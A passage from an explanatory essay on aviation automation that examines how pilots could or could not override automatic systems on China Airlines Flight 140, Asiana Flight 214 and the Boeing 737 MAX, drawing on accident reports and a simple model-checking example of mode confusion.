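On 24 June 1993, Airbus offered a second modification, which extended the disconnection to go-arounds above 400 feet. The Commission concluded that the modification would have switched off the autopilots on Flight 140 and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. The autopilots were on only while the aircraft was above 400 feet, and the first officer was already pushing hard enough to override them.

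China Airlines received the bulletin on 29 July 1993. Airbus had classed it as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", so the airline decided to modify its flight control computers when they next needed repair. It sent none for repair between the bulletin and the crash, though it had sent eight in 1992 and may have expected a short wait.

Flight International reported that Taiwan's aviation authority claimed Airbus had failed to notify its customers, but the airline had recorded receiving the bulletin. Taiwan had a better case against Airbus's explanation, because the Commission found that Airbus had not told airlines clearly why the change mattered or how the three earlier incidents were related. The Commission also thought the French authorities should have pressed Airbus sooner and made the change compulsory.

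A week after the crash, Taiwan ordered China Airlines to make the modification, and the airline finished in September. France made it compulsory in August 1994, with a two-year deadline. The US Federal Aviation Administration set a deadline of 60 days from 2 November. Airbus reclassified the bulletin as "Mandatory" in December.

The NTSB had asked for a broader change, in which sufficient force on the controls would disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode, and an alert would warn pilots whenever the stabilizer was moving. The modification still excluded go-arounds below 400 feet, where the Commission warned that a pilot who pushed against the autopilot could get into the same trouble. There may be a good reason for an exception near the ground, since accidentally nudging the controls just before touchdown could switch off an automatic landing and cause a crash. But the exception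 also makes the effect of a push depend on height as well as mode.

### Crew error or control logic

The Commission listed twelve causal factors and did not rank them. Several concern the crew, and the case against the two pilots is serious. A commentary from the University of Bielefeld raises the question of why pilots with more than 2,600 hours on the A300-600 between them "fought" the autopilot for nearly three-quarters of a minute, when every pilot knows how to disconnect one quickly. That period seems to start at the accidental go-around, since the autopilots were on for only 31 seconds, but even that is a long time at that height. The display showed go-around mode throughout, and the captain read it aloud without checking whether the first officer had managed to change it. The first officer did not mention how heavy the control column was until he had switched the autopilots off.

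Training explains some of this. China Airlines had used a report on the Moscow incident to train crews, but it did so before either pilot joined its A300-600R fleet. The first officer's simulator instructor had ticked off an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but investigators could not find out what the first officer had practised. The captain's checklist did not include the exercise. According to French and Taiwanese officials, the simulator he used at Thai Airways did not reproduce the override in go-around mode, so he could not have learned its effects there.

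Crews had made essentially the same mistake three times before, which strengthens the case against the control logic, because poor training at one airline cannot explain the repetition. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* uses the crash as an example of conflicting goals between an automatic flight system and its crew. Nothing in the cockpit warned the pilots of that conflict, even though the aircraft was receiving opposite commands for its elevators and stabilizer.

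During development, the A300-600 had a warning sound called the "whooler" that played when the stabilizer was moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was trimming it. British regulators found that it sounded too often during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce this, but Airbus removed it entirely for flight with the autopilot in command. The crew of Flight 140 could still have seen the striped trim wheels turning on the central pedestal, or read the position indicator beside them, but the cockpit was dark and they were watching the runway. The Commission thought that a continuous sound would have alerted them. That seems likely, because they would have had to look down to notice any other sign that the stabilizer was moving.

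The crew's mistakes help explain why this flight crashed, since the Helsinki crew recovered from a similar position by trimming. But the Moscow crew recovered partly by luck. A safe design should not depend on pilots working out, within seconds and close to the ground, which part of the aircraft is opposing their inputs.

### What "the pilot can override" leaves out

In one sense, the pilots of Flight 140 could override the autopilot at any time. The first officer did so for half a minute, and the elevators followed his commands. A promise that "the human can always override" is incomplete unless it specifies which input, in which mode, and with what effect on everything else the automation controls. With the autopilot flying a go-around, the A300-600's controls had these effects:

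| Pilot's input | Elevators | Stabilizer | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard push on the column | Follow the pilot | Trims nose up, against the pilot | Stays on |
| Trim switch on the control wheel | No effect | No effect | Stays on |
| Manual trim wheel on the pedestal | No direct effect | Follows the pilot | Switched off in the 1985 incident |
| Landing-mode button | No effect | No effect | Stays in go-around mode |
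| Disconnect button | Return to the pilot | Stays where it is until trimmed | Switches off |

Pushing the column was the most instinctive response and the only one in the table that made the problem worse. The disconnect button was the best choice, but its value depended on when the pilot pressed it. At 20:14:18 it would have returned control of an almost balanced aircraft, but half a minute later it returned control of one with the stabilizer near its limit. Nine days after the crash, Airbus reminded airlines to expect the aircraft to be out of trim when pilots disconnect the autopilot after overriding it.

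An autopilot can also hide a growing imbalance when nobody is pushing against it. BFU's *Autopilot malfunction, Serious incident occurring on December 3, 2002 near Munich* (2004), a report by Germany's air accident investigators, describes an A300-600 whose stabilizer slowly trimmed nose down because of a broken connection and a software error. The autopilot compensated with the elevators until the nose began to drop. When the crew switched it off, the control column jumped forward and the pilot briefly lost control. The aircraft lost 1,000 feet, and one crew member was slightly hurt. The incident began with a technical fault rather than a conflict with the pilots. A technical fault was also involved later on the Boeing 737 MAX, where faulty sensor data led automatic trim to oppose the pilots.

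After Nagoya, the Commission recommended that Airbus study a warning for a stabilizer that nears an out-of-trim position or moves for too long, whether or not the autopilot is on. The crew near Munich had no such warning six years later.

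## An autothrottle that had stopped holding speed: Asiana Flight 214

When a pilot on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, pulled the thrust levers back against the autothrottle, it stopped controlling thrust, as Boeing had intended. The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 140, by contrast, had kept working while the first officer pushed against it. The Asiana pilot expected the autothrottle to take over again when he let go. It did not, and the aircraft slowed until it hit a seawall at San Francisco.

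The autothrottle controls engine thrust by moving the thrust levers between the two pilots. A pilot arms it with a pair of switches and sets a target speed. In its simplest mode it works much like cruise control, adding thrust when the aircraft is too slow and reducing it when too fast. Low speed is more dangerous in an aircraft than in a car because the wings produce less lift as the aircraft slows. The pilot can recover some lift by raising the nose, but doing so without adding thrust slows the aircraft further.

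The 777 also has an automatic low-speed guard that pilots call "wake-up". Cox, who investigated the crew's operation of Flight 214 for the NTSB, describes it in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014). The autothrottle engages by itself if the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold is 8 knots below the reference landing speed.

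The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed whenever it was on. If he moved the levers by hand, he expected it to resume when he released them, just as cruise control resumes when a driver releases the accelerator. He had come from the Airbus A320, and he also expected the 777 to have something like alpha floor, the protection that added full thrust on Flight 140. Albright's *Asiana Airlines 214* reprints long extracts from the NTSB's accident report, including the pilot's interview, with commentary.

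### What HOLD does

The 777's autothrottle controls airspeed only in speed mode, shown as SPD on the cockpit displays. In other modes it sets thrust for a climb or descent, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Flight level change (FLCH), for example, is an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to an altitude the pilot has selected. If that altitude is higher, the autothrottle switches to thrust mode (THR) and adds thrust. If it is lower, the autothrottle brings the thrust levers back to idle.

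The autothrottle then switches to HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so the levers stay where they are. It also switches to HOLD if a pilot moves the levers by hand during an FLCH climb or descent. Cox writes that Boeing created HOLD to give pilots more flexibility, since on older models they had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily.

HOLD is harmless while the autopilot is flying an FLCH descent, because the autopilot controls the speed. If the pilot switches the autopilot off, no automatic system controls it. Wake-up does not work in HOLD either, because it engages a disengaged autothrottle, and in HOLD the autothrottle is technically already engaged. A 2023 retrospective from Informa Markets calls it a paradox that a pilot keeps low-speed protection by disconnecting the autothrottle but loses it by leaving the autothrottle connected in HOLD.

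### San Francisco, 6 July 2013

The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777 who had logged 33 hours in it and more than 10,000 hours in total, according to AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014). An experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the radio glide slope for the runway was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent by eye. He had never done that in a 777 outside a simulator, and he told investigators he found it stressful.

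Air traffic control asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five miles from the runway. By that point the plane was about 400 feet too high. Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later tried the approach from the same position in a simulator and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed.

The trainee set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to go around. He then selected FLCH, apparently to descend faster, though he could not remember doing so. Because 3,000 feet was above the aircraft, the autopilot began a climb and the thrust levers started to move forward. He switched the autopilot off and pulled the levers back to idle, and the autothrottle changed to HOLD. The sequence took about seven seconds.

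The table lists the main events from the NTSB's report. The first two heights are above sea level and the rest are above the ground, but the two measures differ little at San Francisco.

| Local time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 ft | 172 knots | Trainee selects FLCH and the autopilot starts a climb |
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Trainee switches off the autopilot; levers reach idle four seconds later |
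| 11:26:55 | 1,000 ft | 151 knots | Aircraft still above the correct path, descending at 1,500 ft a minute |
| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Aircraft reaches its target speed with the engines at idle |
| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 11:27:43 | About 90 ft | About 110 knots | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
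| 11:27:50 | Seawall | 106 knots | Landing gear and tail hit the wall |

The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, bars on the display that show where to point the nose. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle returns to speed mode when both flight directors are off at the same time. On some approaches, Asiana pilots informally switched both off, then turned the instructor's back on. Seven seconds after the levers reached idle, the trainee called for "flight director off", but the instructor switched off only the trainee's. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash, notes that Boeing's manuals did not mention the effect of switching off both.

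At 500 feet the aircraft was slowing through exactly the right speed. The engines should have been at more than half power, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Asiana's rules called for a go-around, but the crew continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstabilised approaches, according to industry statistics in the NTSB's report.

A row of lights beside the runway shows four reds when a plane is well below the correct path. The trainee recalled thinking that if he saw four reds he would fail his flight and be embarrassed. He raised the nose to avoid going low, which slowed the plane further. At about 200 feet, the instructor noticed that the speed had dropped to 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working, but he did not push the thrust levers forward for about another ten seconds. The NTSB's tests indicated that the plane would probably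 have cleared the ground if a go-around had begun when the alert sounded, 11 seconds before impact. The instructor began the go-around about four seconds after the alert.

The tail broke off and the aircraft spun through most of a circle along the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died, and 49 had serious injuries.

Wake-up would probably have prevented the crash if it had worked in HOLD. The reference landing speed was 132 knots, so the threshold for wake-up was 124 knots. The aircraft was below that speed at 11:27:31, so the autothrottle would have started adding thrust at least 18 seconds before the impact.

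### Why a correct label did not help

The autothrottle's mode appears at the top of each pilot's main display. When the mode changed, a green "HOLD" replaced "THR", and a green box surrounded the new word for ten seconds. The display was correct the whole time, but none of the three pilots remembered seeing the change.

The pilots were busy when the autothrottle stopped holding speed. The trainee had not announced that he was selecting FLCH, though Asiana's procedures required him to, and the instructor was probably waiting for the speed to fall enough to extend the flaps. Albright also questions whether the mode label was prominent enough among everything else on the screen.

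The crew might have misunderstood HOLD even if they had read it. The word doesn't indicate that the autothrottle has stopped protecting the aircraft from low speed, and a pilot could easily take it to mean that the system is holding the speed. HOLD had also been on the display about five minutes earlier, during an ordinary FLCH descent in which the autopilot was controlling the speed. When it reappeared, the autopilot was off. The pilots could tell what HOLD meant for their airspeed only if they also knew whether the autopilot was controlling it.

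A NASA abstract, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, distinguishes trouble identifying the current mode from trouble understanding how the system behaves in that mode. A label can help a pilot identify the mode, but it does little to correct a wrong idea of what the mode does.

The thrust levers were a more direct clue. Unlike the Chrysler gear lever, their position matched what the machine was doing, and they were at idle for 70 seconds. Albright thinks the trainee could not have had his hand on them during the approach, or he would have noticed. Albright is guessing, but Cox reports that none of the pilots could remember where the levers were. A pilot who trusts the autothrottle to move the levers has less reason to check them.

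### The NTSB's findings and Boeing's reply

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) identifies the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late go-around. The contributing factors include fatigue, the trainee's preparation for visual approaches, the instructor's supervision, and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which the NTSB said Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately.

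Before the NTSB met, Boeing told investigators that the pilots were solely to blame and that the autothrottle had worked properly. Asiana argued that design flaws had misled the crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), which reported both positions. After the ruling, Boeing said the evidence did not show that the automatic flight system contributed to the crash. It cited more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

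The crew's failures were serious. On a sunny day with the runway in view, the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward 28 seconds after the aircraft dropped below its target speed. Cox thinks the crew could have landed safely by setting normal approach thrust at 500 feet, whatever they believed about the autothrottle. He counted 20 to 30 compounding errors in the last 14 miles.

However, Boeing's safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. In most of those landings, no pilot pulled back the levers in FLCH and then flew by hand with a flight director still on. The total also leaves out cases where a pilot noticed the falling speed in time. One Asiana ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed on three approaches. He warned his students, including the trainee on Flight 214, but called it an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the system to work that way. According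 to Cox, the warning never reached Asiana's manuals or Boeing.

Other 777 pilots shared the crew's confusion. NTSB investigators described almost exactly the accident sequence to four of Asiana's 777 instructor captains and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two correctly answered that it would go into HOLD and stay there. One did not know, and one thought the levers would move forward again once the pilot let go. Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, asked the head of 777 training at a very large airline how well pilots had understood this before the crash, and was told it was "not well understood at all."

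Regulators had also warned Boeing. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was flying the new 787, which has essentially the same autothrottle. He saw the speed fall and expected the autothrottle to wake up, but it did not. According to a FlightGlobal report, an FAA manager told the NTSB's hearing that it could not wake up because "it was already awake". In 2011 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) called the missing wake-up an inconsistency and suggested removing the exception, though its rules did not require the feature. Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change* reports that, according to Asiana's submission, the FAA had "strongly encouraged" Boeing to provide wake-up in every mode. Boeing kept the design and added a clearer explanation to the 787's manual, while the 777's manual covered the point more briefly.

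At the hearing, the retired Boeing test pilot John Cashman defended the design as part of a philosophy the company had followed for 31 years. "We try to let him be the decider," he said of the pilot, according to a Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News. That is a good reason for the autothrottle to give way when a pilot pulls the levers back, but a poor one for leaving wake-up out of HOLD. Boeing already allowed the autothrottle to add thrust after a pilot had disconnected it, and a pilot who briefly overrides the levers has hardly made a firmer decision to fly slowly than one who switches the system off.

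The NTSB wanted changes to design as well as training. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls airspeed and to use the results to make future cockpits more intuitive. It also sought requirements for a low-energy alert suited to the phase of flight. Boeing had designed the existing alert to prevent stalls in cruise. On approach, a useful alert would also have to account for the aircraft's height and the time its engines need to build up thrust.

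### Earlier research on mode confusion

Pilots first reported mode errors on modern flight decks in the late 1980s, according to Nadine Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*. She and David Woods were among the first to study these errors systematically. The collection they prepared for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993), includes a study of pilots' experiences with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, and an experiment on how well pilots understood that system and kept track of it. Pilots can report surprises that no experimenter would have thought of, but only if they noticed them. An experimenter can put every pilot in the same situation and record errors the pilots miss.

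The collection also contains a paper on mode error whose title quotes the question "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" In a later version, *How in the world did we ever get into that mode*, Sarter and Woods argued that designers who add modes without helping people keep track of them create new kinds of error. Older devices mostly changed mode when somebody pressed a button. An aircraft can also change mode when it reaches a certain altitude, or when a pilot moves a different control, as happened on Flight 214. Sarter testified at the Asiana hearing that researchers had seen such problems in many kinds of cockpit and in pilots with different levels of experience.

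Official reviews reached similar conclusions. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, which a working group of government and industry specialists published two months after the crash, recommended better training and procedures in the near term. For the longer term, it recommended that designers reduce the number and complexity of modes and give pilots better feedback when modes change. An FAA advisory committee later recommended that airlines train crews to recover by hand from the "unintended autoflight states" already known for each type of aircraft.

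The order of these remedies is understandable, since an airline can change its training in months and a new cockpit takes many years. But it leaves pilots to compensate for confusing logic throughout the life of the aircraft. A list of known states also covers only those that someone has already encountered.

### Finding mode confusion before an accident

Engineers can use software to search for some of these states. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, 2002) and *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (John Rushby, 2002) describe similar methods. Both represent the machine as a state machine, which is a list of modes with rules for how each input changes the mode. A second, usually simpler, state machine represents how the operator believes the machine works. A program feeds the same inputs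 to both state machines and searches for any sequence after which they no longer match.

A much simplified model of the 777 autothrottle shows how this works. The model has three modes, SPD, THR and HOLD. The pilot can select FLCH with a higher altitude set or pull the levers to idle. Selecting FLCH moves the autothrottle from SPD to THR. Pulling the levers to idle has no lasting effect in SPD, but in THR it moves the autothrottle to HOLD. The model leaves out the inputs that end HOLD.

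The pilot's beliefs come from the Asiana instructor who expected the levers to advance again. His version of the autothrottle has the same rules for FLCH as the real one, but it has no HOLD because he thinks pulling the levers never changes the mode. The search starts with both versions in SPD, tries each input, and repeats this for every new combination of modes it reaches.

| Actual mode / pilot's belief | After selecting FLCH | After pulling the levers to idle |
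|---|---|---|
| SPD / SPD | THR / THR | SPD / SPD |
| THR / THR | THR / THR | **HOLD / THR** |
| HOLD / THR | HOLD / THR | HOLD / THR |

The search ends after six steps because no new combinations are left. It finds one disagreement, and the shortest way to reach it is to select FLCH and then pull the levers back, as the trainee did. Trying the inputs in the opposite order, or each one separately from speed mode, would not reveal the problem. A real autopilot has far too many combinations to check by hand, so engineers use a program called a model checker to explore them.

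The result also helps engineers compare remedies. They could keep the autothrottle in THR when a pilot pulls the levers back. That would remove the disagreement, but the pilot would have to hold the levers against a system still commanding thrust for a climb, which would recreate the conflict on Flight 140. They could teach pilots about HOLD, but pilots would have to remember the lesson at a busy moment. Or they could make wake-up work in HOLD. The pilot would still be wrong about the mode, but the autothrottle would do what he expected when the aircraft got too slow. The search therefore needs to look for disagreements that affect the task, rather than every difference in mode names.

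Rushby tested his method on the autopilot of the MD-88, an older airliner, and reproduced a sequence that had caused simulator crews to miss their assigned altitude. Because he already knew about the incident, the result is stronger evidence that a model checker can explain such surprises than that it would have predicted them.

The method depends heavily on which pilot beliefs engineers give it. Degani and Heymann suggested taking them from manuals and training, but Asiana's instructors had learned from the same airline and still gave three different answers. A search that assumed an ideal pilot who knew about HOLD would have found nothing wrong with the 777.

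Missed inputs are also hard to handle. The instructor on Flight 214 probably never noticed the trainee selecting FLCH, so his beliefs would have been out of date even if he understood the system perfectly. Engineers can model this by letting the machine change mode while the pilot's belief stays the same. But then almost any unnoticed change counts as a disagreement, and somebody has to judge which ones are likely and dangerous.

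A simple search like this one also leaves out time, physics and attention. It can show that the autothrottle may not do what the pilot expects, but it can't show that the aircraft will lose more than 40 knots in the next minute, or that a tired trainee worried about failing his flight will be slow to notice.

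## Keeping the old cockpit: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could carry over nearly everything they knew. That aim affected how Boeing built, documented and explained the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could trim the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, and all 346 people on board died.

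Much of what is known about the MAX's development comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgments about motive are open to dispute, but many rest on Boeing's own emails and test records.

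### The common type rating

Airline pilots need a qualification called a type rating for each type of large aircraft they fly. Variants of one type can share a rating if regulators consider them similar enough. Pilots who move between these variants need only "differences training", so an airline can train its crews more cheaply and schedule them more freely.

The FAA grades this training from Level A, for which reading a bulletin can be enough, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete with computer lessons and a test. In May 2013 the MAX's chief project engineer listed 14 open risks to the programme. One was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and he mentioned the addition of MCAS among the concerns. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, $1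 million off each aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

The need for MCAS stemmed from the original 737's design. Boeing had built the first 737, certified in 1967, low to the ground so that passengers could board by stairs and ground crews could load luggage by hand. On the 737 Next Generation (NG), the generation before the MAX, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Airbus was selling a more efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. To fit larger engines under the old wing, it mounted them further forward and higher.

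The engines' new position made the nose more likely to pitch up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the control column also became slacker as the pilot pulled it back, although regulations required a smooth change in force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, it turned to software that would tilt the stabilizer to push the nose down.

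Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, writes that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. MCAS was therefore partly a way to preserve the convention that the column resists more as the aircraft approaches a stall.

### How MCAS trimmed the nose down

In the version the FAA certified in 2017, MCAS could act when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack appeared too high. The MAX had a sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

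Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. Boeing's original limit was 0.6 degrees, when MCAS acted only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect.

MCAS stopped if a pilot used the trim switch on the control wheel. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly. Two full activations without correction would bring the stabilizer close to its nose-down limit. If the pilot corrected by less than MCAS had added, the stabilizer would end up further nose-down each time.

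Some of Boeing's engineers had seen parts of this problem. In December 2015 one of them, who was authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf, asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 a colleague answered a similar question by writing, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. That same month, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of trim. This had happened to the crew at Nagoya in 1994, who were also fighting an automatic system that trimmed against them.

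### Why pulling the column did not stop MCAS

Earlier 737s had a simple defence against runaway trim, a fault that keeps driving the stabilizer in one direction. If the stabilizer was trimming nose down and the pilot pulled back on the control column, switches connected to the column interrupted the trim. The pilot didn't have to diagnose the fault first, since almost any pilot will pull back when the nose drops unexpectedly.

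This convention rested on the assumption that automatic trim opposing the pilot must be a mistake, which was not true of MCAS. Boeing wanted MCAS to trim nose down while a pilot was pulling back in a tight turn. The column switches would have interrupted it, so Boeing made MCAS bypass them. Pulling back could still interrupt other kinds of runaway trim on the MAX, but not MCAS, and nothing about the column showed the difference.

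To stop MCAS for the rest of the flight, the pilots had to use two cutout switches on the central pedestal. These cut power to the stabilizer's electric trim motor, so the crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted MCAS activation as runaway trim and follow the existing checklist. The checklist described trim that moved continuously, but MCAS paused whenever the pilot trimmed against it.

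Boeing had already put MCAS on the KC-46, its tanker for the US Air Force. The Air Force says that version compares two sensors and gives priority to the pilot's control inputs. An international panel of aviation authorities, which the FAA set up after the crashes, thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have presented MCAS on the MAX as something new.

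### What Boeing told regulators and pilots

In November 2012 Boeing considered a cockpit light that would show when MCAS had failed to activate. It dropped the idea because an existing light for the Speed Trim System would cover such failures. Speed Trim, which earlier 737s also had, automatically adjusts the stabilizer to help keep the aircraft's speed stable.

The following spring, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to the meeting records, the problem was that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because a new name meant changes to manuals and training. The employees worried that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep the name MCAS internally but describe the system externally as an addition to Speed Trim. The employee who represented the FAA's interests approved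 the plan.

Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators, by name and as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS's existence from the FAA. The more serious complaint is that the information Boeing provided was incomplete and scattered. The international panel found that Boeing's certification documents would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of MCAS's inputs and limits. FAA and Boeing staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed discussion, but none was specifically about MCAS.

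On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved the change that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the change. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, later said that training material should cover what pilots need to fly the aircraft rather than details of its systems. That rule is sensible for most software, but pilots of earlier 737s had reason to expect that pulling back on the control column would interrupt the trim, which was no longer always true on the MAX. Indonesia's accident report, which the committee quotes, says that a crew unaware of MCAS might have mistaken it for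 Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

### The four-second assumption and two crashes

Boeing's internal records listed about four seconds as a typical reaction time to unwanted MCAS activation, but they also included a November 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. Boeing repeated this finding in updates to an internal document between 2015 and 2018. It never told the FAA, since no rule specifically required it to.

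The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure because Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the stabilizer but not the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On both accident flights, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots had to work out which warning mattered while the stabilizer was pushing the nose down.

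The Lion Air aircraft had shown the fault a day earlier, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a workshop had miscalibrated the sensor and that the airline failed to catch the error after installing it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to respond. They used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

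On 29 October 2018 the next crew took off from Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming it back up, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less. *Lion Air Flight 610*, an unsigned web history of the crash, reports that the first officer pulled the column with 103 pounds of force near the end. On an earlier 737, pulling back on the column would have interrupted runaway trim. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

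Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information. On 10 March 2019, their left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, showing about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. That was the correct remedy, but the stabilizer was already well out of trim and the aircraft was flying very fast. The crew could not trim by hand. They appear to have restored electrical power to use the normal trim switches, which also allowed MCAS to act again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

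| | Boeing's assumption | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to MCAS | Correct the trim after about 4 seconds | Captain trimmed back repeatedly; first officer trimmed less | Captain trimmed back, but not fully |
| Cutout switches | Use them if the trim keeps moving | Never used | Used after about 35 seconds, then reversed |
| Other warnings | Not included in the simulator tests | Stall warning; airspeed and altitude displays disagreed | Stall warning; airspeed and altitude displays disagreed |

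MCAS was not the only cause. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. The report also blamed the airline's maintenance and pilots, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). American and French investigators later criticised Ethiopia's final report for paying too little attention to the crew of Flight 302, who had left the engines near take-off thrust as the aircraft gained speed.

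These criticisms help explain why two crews failed to recover, but they don't justify Boeing's assumption. Three crews faced this failure, including one flying to Jakarta the night before the Lion Air crash, and the NTSB concluded that none responded as Boeing had expected. The crew that landed safely had a third pilot to help.

### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. The new software compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On both accident flights, the difference was several times larger than that.

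Boeing also limited what MCAS can do when the sensors agree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so it cannot keep adding to an earlier input. It also cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. This restores the most important part of the old convention, which is that pulling back is enough to control the aircraft's pitch, even though it may not stop the trim.

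The FAA required pilots to train in a simulator, including practice with MCAS, before flying the MAX. Boeing's engineers had spent years trying to avoid that requirement. At the committee's October 2019 hearing, a senior Boeing engineer acknowledged that pilots wanted more information and said the company would add it to the manuals. By January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion.

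When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. Software can respond by switching MCAS off, but the pilots still have to decide which airspeed to trust and whether a stall warning is genuine.

### The crew-alerting exemption

Most newly designed airliners since 1982 have had a central system for warning pilots about faults. Boeing's version, the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), displays failures together and helps pilots decide which to handle first. The MAX mostly kept the separate lights and warnings of earlier 737s.

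Boeing knew this arrangement did not meet the latest FAA rule. In an internal presentation in June 2012, the company warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. It proposed asking for an exception on the grounds that compliance was impractical. The FAA granted the exception. It recorded that a major reason for the request was to keep a "common flight deck philosophy" across the 737 fleet.

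EICAS would not have stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer. Some experts told reporters that it might have reduced the crews' confusion, which is plausible given how many warnings they faced. The NTSB wrote in September 2019 that several simultaneous alerts can increase pilots' workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure.

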